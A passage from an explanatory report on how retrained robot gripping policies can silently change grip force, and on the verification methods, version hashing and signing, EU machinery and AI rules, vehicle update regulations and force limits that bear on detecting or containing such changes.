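| ReluDiff | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | Largest digit network | 22 of 100 | – |
| NeuroDiff | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | Aircraft, ε = 0.05 | All | – |
| NeuroDiff | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | Aircraft, ε = 0.01 | All but 5 | – |
| VeryDiff | Units removed, sometimes retrained | Aircraft, ε = 0.05 | 150 of 306 | 153 |
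| VeryDiff | Weights removed, then retrained | Digits, ε = 1 | 484 of 3,200 | 310 |

The ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tests were easy, because cutting weights to 16 bits barely changes a network. The last row is closest to a policy update, because further training had changed the weights. VeryDiff left three quarters of those cases undecided after two minutes each. Tracking the difference between the two networks still helped a lot, since the same tool proved only 106 cases without it.

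Teuber and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the weights move further apart and when networks have four hidden layers instead of two. Consecutive policy versions may have similar weights, but they have dozens of layers. The advantage also depends on the type of output. For OpenVLA, which chooses among fixed values, an engineer would ask whether both versions pick the same one. On the corresponding question for digit recognition, VeryDiff proved 1,401 cases when it tracked the difference between the two networks and 1,433 when it did not.

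### The distance to a VLA

A VLA with 3 billion weights is about 750 times as large as the largest digit network. AgiBot's online updates change only the action expert, but that part alone has 300 million weights, 75 times as many as the digit network. The action expert also runs several times to turn noise into a chunk of actions, so a verifier would have to follow the difference between the two versions through the expert's layers on each run, for every possible starting noise.

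Most of these results date from 2020, and verifiers for single networks can now handle larger networks. To test memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights but only one hidden layer. Splitting the calculation across two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. But on a deeper digit-recognition network, the same method changed the bounds by more than 700, far too much to be useful. Another method left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

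Recent work on comparisons mostly addresses other questions. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs and describes such verification as much underexplored. Its 817 test problems still use networks for aircraft, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies VeryDiff's method to the same kind of question.

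*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs implement the same large model. This check could help a robot maker who moves a policy to new software, but it doesn't compare weights from before and after training.

### What worst-case hardness means

Larger computers may not be enough to prove that two versions grip alike. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running both networks, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

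The proof shows that comparing two networks is at least as hard as verifying one. Given a question about a single network, one can build a second network that differs from it by ε or more only where a certain condition holds. Finding such a difference then answers the original question.

Proving that two networks behave exactly alike can be easier than proving that they behave nearly alike. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that a program can quickly decide whether a network with one hidden layer computes a single linear function. The difference between two such networks is also a network with one hidden layer, so the same method can test whether that difference is zero everywhere. The problem becomes hard with two or more hidden layers.

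Proving that two versions match becomes computationally hard, even for networks with one hidden layer, when small differences are allowed. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for checking that a single output stays below a limit, for example that the new version never closes the gripper more than 2 mm further than the old one.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular pair of networks may still be easy to compare. NeuroDiff proved one property for 42 aircraft networks in a total of 2.3 seconds. The theorems don't rule out a proof for some pair of VLAs with 3 billion weights. But if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no tool can be fast on every pair, so a robot maker can't count on getting an answer before the next update is due.

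### All camera images of a mug

Even with unlimited computing power, the engineer would have to state which inputs the proof should cover. This is simple for the aircraft networks, because each input is a physical quantity with a known range. For a camera, the proof should cover every image of a mug that the robot might encounter, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

The digit tests instead used small regions around known images. In one test, Paulsen and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 3 of 255 gray levels. NeuroDiff later handled changes of up to 6 levels. But moving a mug by one centimeter changes some pixels by far more. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that such small regions are not necessarily meaningful.

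Larger regions soon include images that no camera would take. Suppose a camera has two pixels, and a white mug covers either the left or the right one. The two possible images are (255, 0) and (0, 255). To include both, each pixel's range must run from 0 to 255, which allows 65,536 images, including one with two mugs and one with none. The versions might agree on both real images but differ on one of the others, and the proof would then fail because of an image the camera would never take.

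Splitting such a region is also impractical. Halving the range of every input gives 32 smaller regions for five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels in a digit image. An engineer could instead describe the scene with a few numbers, such as the mug's position, and have a simulator draw the image. The verifier would then have to include the simulator's calculations, and the proof would hold only for images the simulator can draw.

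### From millimeters to newtons

A bound on the commands is not yet a bound on the force, because a stiffer controller can make the same network grip harder. The proof therefore needs a model of the gripper and the object. If the object is rigid, the controller stays the same and the policy doesn't sense force, the model is simple:

force difference ≤ stiffness × ε

With ε = 2 mm, the forces differ by at most 1 N.

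If the policy reads the motor current, a small difference can grow. Suppose the new version closes by at most g millimeters more for each additional newton. Once both grips are steady,

force difference ≤ stiffness × ε / (1 − stiffness × g)

provided that stiffness × g is below 1. In the earlier example with motor current, the commands differed by 2.4 mm at the same reading, and g was 1.6 mm/N. The limit is therefore 0.5 × 2.4 / (1 − 0.8) = 6 N, which is exactly the increase from 10 to 16 N.

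Unlike replay, a proof could cover every reading up to the gripper's maximum. It would need ε, from comparing the two versions, and g, from comparing the new version's commands at different readings, the kind of question Fukuda and colleagues study.

A real gripper is more complicated than this formula, because objects deform and fingers move before they settle. Some tools can verify a network together with the system it controls. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can handle a network that keeps a car a safe distance from other vehicles. To use such a tool on a gripper, someone would have to model the motor, the fingers and the contact, and errors in that model could make the proven limit wrong.

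According to Teuber and colleagues, no available tool for proving equivalence fully accounts for rounding errors when the network runs. A policy that runs in bfloat16 could therefore slightly exceed a proven limit.

### A controller small enough to prove

A robot maker could make proof easier by dividing the work between two networks. The large policy would decide where and when to grip and how much force to request, and a small separate network would set the finger opening. The small network might have five inputs: the current opening, the closing speed, the motor current, a slip signal and the requested force. An engineer can write down the range of each input. The aircraft networks also have five inputs, and ReluDiff was designed for controllers with few inputs.

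If the proof succeeded, it would cover every combination of readings within those ranges, including untested ones. If it failed, the tool might return a set of readings for which the old controller commands 40 mm and the new one 28 mm. Some reported counterexamples are false alarms caused by loose bounds, but running both networks on the readings immediately shows whether their outputs differ. The engineer could then try to recreate the readings on a test bench and measure the force.

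The proof would not cover the large policy, however. If an update made that policy request 16 N instead of 10 N, the small controller would grip harder without having changed at all. (A limit on the motor current would cap the force in either case.)

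## Who can know about the change when the new version is loaded?

For a policy with billions of weights, a proof that the grip has stayed the same is out of reach for now. When a robot takes up a new version, the people and programs around it have to rely on whatever else they know about the file. That can include five different things:

- which file the robot is loading
- who made the file
- what the makers wanted training to change
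- what tests of the new version showed
- what the version will do in this workplace, with the objects that are there

The table shows who can have each of these before the robot first moves. The integrator is the company that combines an arm, a gripper and a policy into a working installation, and the operator is the business that runs it. The loading software fetches and starts the new file. On some robots, a language model directs the policy by splitting a job, such as packing an order, into short tasks.

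| | Which file | Who made it | Intended change | Test results | Behavior in this workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own | No |
| Integrator | Yes | Yes | If told | Its own, if there is time | In part |
| Operator | If told | If told | If told | If told | Knows the objects but not the commands |
| Loading software | Yes | Yes | Only from an attached description | Can replay recordings | For recorded situations |
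| Directing model | If told | If told | If told | If told | Expects the old behavior |
| Policy | No | No | No | No | Outputs only the next commands |

### Hashes and signatures

The loading software can identify the file it has received by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. The supplier publishes the hash of the new version, and the robot computes the hash of the file it downloaded. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, because the chance of two different files matching by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

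Similar files get unrelated hashes. If a single weight out of 3 billion changes, about half of the hash's 256 bits change, just as they would if the supplier had replaced the whole network. Two different hashes therefore show that the files differ, but not by how much or in what way. Swapping the two units in the four-weight network would change the hash but leave the force at 10 N.

A matching hash can also give false reassurance if it covers only the weights, because the stored range or the controller's stiffness may have changed. A supplier can guard against this by also hashing the stored range, image processing and controller settings, and listing all the hashes in one document, called a manifest. If only the hash of the controller settings has changed, nobody needs to search the weights for the cause.

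Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who made the file. To show that, the supplier signs the manifest. Its software combines the manifest's hash with a secret key to produce a signature, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these files, though that person could have stolen the key. The signature on an old version normally remains valid, so the loading software should also compare version numbers to catch out-of-date files.

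The supplier could add a line about grip to the manifest, for example that the mean force on rigid boxes is 16 N. The signature would then show who made the claim, but not whether the claim was correct.

### Three parties and one jar

Suppose the robot is about to pick up a rigid jar that is 70 mm wide and cracks at 18 N. If both versions command the same opening as for the box, the forces are

old version: 0.5 × (70 − 40) = 15 N

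new version: 0.5 × (70 − 28) = 21 N

The old version holds the jar safely and the new one breaks it. Predicting this takes only simple arithmetic, but no single party has all the numbers. The training team can find the gripper opening each version commands by replay, at least for objects in its recordings. The integrator knows the stiffness of the installed gripper. Only the operator knows that jars will arrive tomorrow and how much force they can take.

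The training team comes closest to knowing why the new version exists. If boxes were slipping, for example, the team may have asked the people giving demonstrations to squeeze harder. It can then announce the firmer grip, because the change was intentional. In fleet training, the objective is successful episodes, and nobody chooses a grip force. The team can report that it wanted fewer failed deliveries without knowing that the grip has changed. If the learner sends out new versions automatically, as AgiBot's does, a robot may run a version that nobody has looked at.

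An integrator can try the new version on a copy of the installation and compare the results with those of its original acceptance tests. This gives better information than the supplier's tests because the copy has the same gripper and controller as the installation. However, it takes time, and the integrator may no longer be involved once the installation is running.

The loading software could detect some changes before the robot's first movement. It has the new file and often the old one, and the robot has stored recordings from its own workplace. The software could replay those recordings through the new version and compare the commands with the old version's. If the policy needs 0.1 seconds per chunk, replaying 500 recorded observations takes 50 seconds, slightly longer than the 38 seconds AgiBot's updates typically take to reach a robot. The comparison would reveal the 12 mm shift for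 boxes, but it would reveal the change for the jar only if the robot had already handled one.

### Why the policy can't report its own change

The policy contains everything that training changed, but it can't identify those changes. It computes its outputs from its current weights and from camera and sensor data, and neither includes the old version.

Suppose one old version gripped with 10 N and another with 20 N, and further training turned both into the same new version, which grips with 16 N. The correct report would be "6 N more" in the first case and "4 N less" in the second. Since the new network is identical in both cases, it would give the same report for the same input, and that report would be wrong in at least one case. Real training runs are unlikely to end at identical weights, and the weights may keep some trace of the starting point. The argument shows only that the network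 needn't contain such a trace.

Most policies would also be unable to give the report, because their outputs are motor commands and no motor command means "firmer than last week".

There is some evidence that language models, which do have words, can describe tendencies they acquired in training. *Tell me about yourself: LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) examines when such awareness arises. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict properties of their own behavior in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behavior better than a different model trained on the same data did, which suggests that it drew on more than the data. When the researchers changed a model's behavior, its predictions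 changed as well.

The change in predictions matters most for updates, because it means that a model's description of itself can stay accurate after further training. But that description covers only current behavior. Someone can compare the two versions by asking both the same question, but this requires access to the old version or a record of its answers. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained come closer to reporting a change directly, though only for a kind of change they were trained on in thousands of other versions.

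Probably none of this carries over to a robot. These models use words to describe behavior that is itself in words, whereas a policy controls its grip by outputting a stream of numbers. An engineer could try asking the language model in a VLA's backbone, but AgiBot's online training changes only the action expert. Unless the backbone receives information from the action expert, its answer will be the same before and after the update.

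Even a policy that knew its own weights perfectly would know only that it commands an opening of 28 mm, not how much force this produces.

### A directing model that expects the old grip

A language model that directs the policy could read an update notice and plan accordingly, but loading the new policy doesn't by itself give the model any information. Its expectations about the gripper come from its training, a written description of the robot and records of earlier runs, none of which change when the policy is loaded. If the description gives a grip force of 10 N, the model will keep planning with 10 N.

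Watching the robot doesn't correct the expectation either, because a box gripped at 10 N looks the same as one gripped at 16 N. The first visible sign may be a cracked jar, which the model could easily attribute to a flaw in the jar.

Force measurements would help, but a long record of the old version can drown them out. Suppose the model receives the average of all logged grasps. After 1,000 grasps at 10 N with the old version and 10 at 16 N with the new one, the average is

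(1,000 × 10 + 10 × 16) / 1,010 ≈ 10.06 N

The new version would need another 990 grasps to raise the average to 13 N, which is still 3 N too low. If every log entry includes the hash of the version that was running, the software can average the new version's grasps separately and get about 16 N after a few grasps. The hash contains no information about grip, but it shows which measurements may no longer apply.

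Before the first measurement, the directing model can do little more than treat the grip force as unknown. If someone has told it about the update, that may be enough for it to start with the cardboard boxes and leave the jars for later.

### What operators learn from update notices

Intrinsic's *Software update policy* covers updates to the whole of Flowstate, the company's software for building and running robot applications, not just to the weights of a control policy. During the Beta phase, updates normally arrive every Monday between 17:00 and 20:00 UTC. Intrinsic may automatically stop applications running on robots during that time to prevent unexpected problems. The company warns that updates will probably require changes to existing applications, and it does not promise backward compatibility.

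An operator can therefore plan for the time of the update and for a possible stop, but has to rely on the release notes to learn what a particular update changes. If a device is off when an operating system update is due, it installs the update shortly after someone next turns it on. The update may then take effect on Tuesday morning, with a worker present who knows nothing about it.

Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026), a trade-press report from November, describes five improvements in a recent update to a humanoid robot. Owners can now play audio from the Ximalaya service by voice command, switch off the robot's voice responses in a quiet room, and control several robots together through the cloud. The robot can also dance to background music, and it starts to put itself into storage when its battery falls below 5%.

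The battery feature is a change in physical behavior, and the report gives the exact threshold, so an owner knows when to expect the movement. None of the five improvements concerns grip or force. According to Gasgoo, the earlier V3.0 upgrade had covered "movement performance", among other things. That phrase is broad enough to include almost any change in how a robot moves or how hard it pushes. (Noetix's own notices may be more specific.)

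A one-line notice for the invented gripper could be as concrete as the battery threshold: "On rigid boxes 60 mm wide, the grip force rises from 10 to 16 N; glass not tested." But the supplier can write this only if it has measured the force with both versions. If nobody intended or measured the change, even a conscientious supplier will leave it out.

### What the law requires of machines

In the EU, industrial robots fall under machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan (2026) notes. The regulation requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for at least 10 years after they put a machine on the market. An authority can ask for any source code or programming logic in that documentation when it needs the code or logic to check that the machine meets the safety requirements.

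The regulation defines source code as the currently installed software in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The weights of a policy hardly fit that description. Authorities can also request any other information they need to establish conformity, which may include the weights. They would then have to interpret the same billions of numbers as the engineer who tried to find the firmer grip by subtraction.

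These documents go to the authorities. The user receives instructions, which must cover safe use and any precautions and identify the product model. A robot's product model stays the same when it loads a new policy version.

The regulation classes some later changes that affect safety as substantial modifications, which can be made "by physical or digital means". A policy update is clearly a digital change, but it qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that need changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

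The firmer grip would probably not meet this definition. A manufacturer that regularly sends out new versions has planned the update, even if it didn't plan the effect on the gripper, and the definition leaves open whether planning the update is enough. The risk may well increase, for instance if the robot breaks glass near people. But if the operator can solve the problem by lowering the motor's limit, the machine needs no new guard or stronger frame. The case is less clear when the integrator is the legal manufacturer of the installation and another company sends the updates, since the integrator may have planned neither the update nor its effect.

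A standard on protecting machinery against corruption is also in preparation. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a sales page for the draft prEN 50742, lists tracing logs and cryptography among its subjects and mentions logging and the collection of evidence. Such logs can help establish which software a machine was running when an accident happened. They record files and interventions, so they would show which version broke the jar, but not why it gripped harder.

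### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of substantial modification. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left that definition unchanged but took machinery out of most of the Act from 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and none of them requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

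The AI Act's protections are supposed to carry over to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording, under which the European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, logs and monitoring after sale, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. How much a supplier will have to record about a retrained policy depends largely on how the Commission writes those requirements.

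Who can know also depends on whether a gripping policy counts as high-risk. One condition is that the AI is either a safety component or itself a regulated product. Under the amended Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Lawmakers explain in the introduction to the amendment that AI intended only for automation or better performance has no safety function. A policy that packs boxes seems to fall into that group. But it might still count as a safety component if its malfunction could injure someone, and a robot maker and an injured worker could read the definition differently.

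AI systems that remain fully under the Act have a grace period if the maker sold the first unit of the same type before the rules apply. A significant change to the design ends the grace period. The amendment's introduction doesn't specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a design change.

### Vehicles as a comparison

The rules for cars and trucks are more specific about updates. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to document each update. The records must include the update's purpose, the systems or functions it may affect, its effect on approved systems, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

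Before the update begins, vehicle users must be able to find out its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long it should take and which functions won't be available in the meantime, according to slides from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021). Afterwards, users must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what it changed.

In the EU, the regulation has applied since 6 July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers issue updates that affect approved characteristics of vehicles already on the road, and since 7 July 2024 to new types in general. These dates come from *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. Since 7 July 2026 the rules have also covered new complete vehicles that receive such updates. They will apply to vehicles built in several stages from 7 July 2029.

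Two parts of the regulation would suit robots well. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the definitions, which count a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update. Raising the gripper's stiffness from 0.5 to 0.8 N/mm would therefore need the same documentation as new weights. Manufacturers must also be able to uniquely identify every software version, the data for checking its integrity, such as a hash, and the relevant hardware. Approved systems can also have an identification number for their software, though regulators are still clarifying how these numbers work under a later series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

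Even these rules might not reveal a firmer grip. A maker can name only the effects it knows about. Since any training can affect any movement of a neural policy, the safest entry under "functions that the update may affect" would be all of them, which wouldn't help anyone identify the change. If the validation tests counted deliveries, a version that delivers more boxes than its predecessor would pass even if it also gripped harder.

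### A record of measured changes

A supplier that wants to go further could attach a table of measurements to every version. For the invented gripper it might look like this:

| Object | Opening, old | Opening, new | Force, old | Force, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid box, 60 mm | 40 mm | 28 mm | 10 N | 16 N |
| Sponge, 60 mm | 40 mm | 28 mm | 5 N | 8 N |
| Jar, 70 mm | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

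The openings are included because the forces apply only to the supplier's own gripper. On a gripper with a stiffness of 0.8 N/mm, the same commands put 16 N on the box with the old version and 25.6 N with the new one. An integrator who added the supplier's 6 N increase to the old force would expect 22 N. The integrator can use the openings to calculate the correct force.

The row for the jar is useful even though it contains no measurements. It gives the operator a reason to test jars before the robot handles them, and a model directing the robot could use it to avoid jars. The record should also name the gripper, the controller settings and the number of grasps. The supplier can include the record in the signed manifest so that it stays with the right version.

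### The first grasp as a test

An operator who has no such record can have the robot grip a dummy object with a force sensor inside before it resumes work. This tests the whole chain from the camera to the fingers, including the stored range and the controller. If the force varies little between grasps, a few grasps will usually be enough to detect a shift as large as 6 N.

However, the operator learns this only after the robot has moved, and only about one object. If a dummy box reads 16 N instead of 10 N, the operator knows that something has changed and can hold back the jars, but an unchanged reading doesn't show that the jars are safe. The policy may treat the dummy differently from the real goods if it looks different, so it helps to put the sensor inside an ordinary carton. If only a few dummies are available, it's best to copy the objects whose usual grip force is closest to the force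 that damages them.

Testing every version also conflicts with rapid updates. If the sensor test takes two minutes and a new version arrives every few minutes, the robot will spend much of its day being tested. The operator could load new versions only once per shift, but a learner that needs fresh data from its latest version would probably improve more slowly.

### Releasing in stages and going back

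In a staged release, a few robots get the new version first. If 10 robots out of 500 run it for a day and make 200 grasps each, the supplier can compare those 2,000 grasps with those of the other 490 robots, which are still running the old version. Because both groups work on the same day, a new kind of carton or a change in the weather is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the update. The supplier should choose the 10 robots at random and has to record force, or at least motor current. An object that occurs at only one customer's site will probably be missing from the first stage, in which case the new version is first tried on it when that customer's robot is updated.

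If the new version grips too hard, the operator can go back to the old one, as long as the robot has kept it. The robot has to restore everything in the manifest together, because the update may have changed the stored range or the stiffness as well as the weights. In a fleet that keeps learning, the next version may also grip too hard, because the reward that favored a firm grip hasn't changed.

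Zastrow's summary of the vehicle rules also includes restoring the previous version when an update fails. A policy that grips with 16 N has installed correctly and behaves as determined by its weights, so no error would trigger a rollback, and someone has to notice the force first.

### A limit that works without knowing

A limit on grip force works even if nobody notices the change. With the motor limited to 12 N, the new version grips the jar with 12 N instead of 21 N. The limit has the same effect whether the stronger grip comes from the weights, the stored range or the stiffness. It also holds for objects nobody has tested.

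The limit restricts what the robot can carry. Two fingers hold an object by friction, and the heaviest mass they can lift is

mass = 2 × friction coefficient × force / (9.81 + upward acceleration)

with the acceleration in m/s². For a friction coefficient of 0.5 and slow movements, 12 N holds up to about 1.2 kg. If the new version also lifts at 3 m/s², the same 12 N holds only 0.94 kg. A box weighing 1 kg would then slip, although it would have stayed in place at 16 N. An update that makes the arm faster can thus turn a safe limit into a cause of drops, so the operator has to check the limit against the new movements as well as the new grip.

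The update must also be unable to change the force limit. If the supplier's package can overwrite the controller settings, a new version could raise the limit along with the grip force. A separate setting that only the operator can change prevents this. A motor too weak to exceed the limit would also work, but it would be too weak for heavier goods. Most grippers estimate force only approximately, from motor current, and fingers that close quickly can briefly exceed the set force when they hit an object. The operator should therefore set the limit somewhat below the force that causes damage.

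A single force limit can't suit every object. The egg in Lee and Lim's experiment should break at 1 N, so a limit of 12 N would not protect it. A robot that handles both eggs and boxes needs a separate limit for each, and something has to recognize the egg before the fingers close. If the directing model does this, it needs information about how much force an egg can take, but not about which version of the policy is running.
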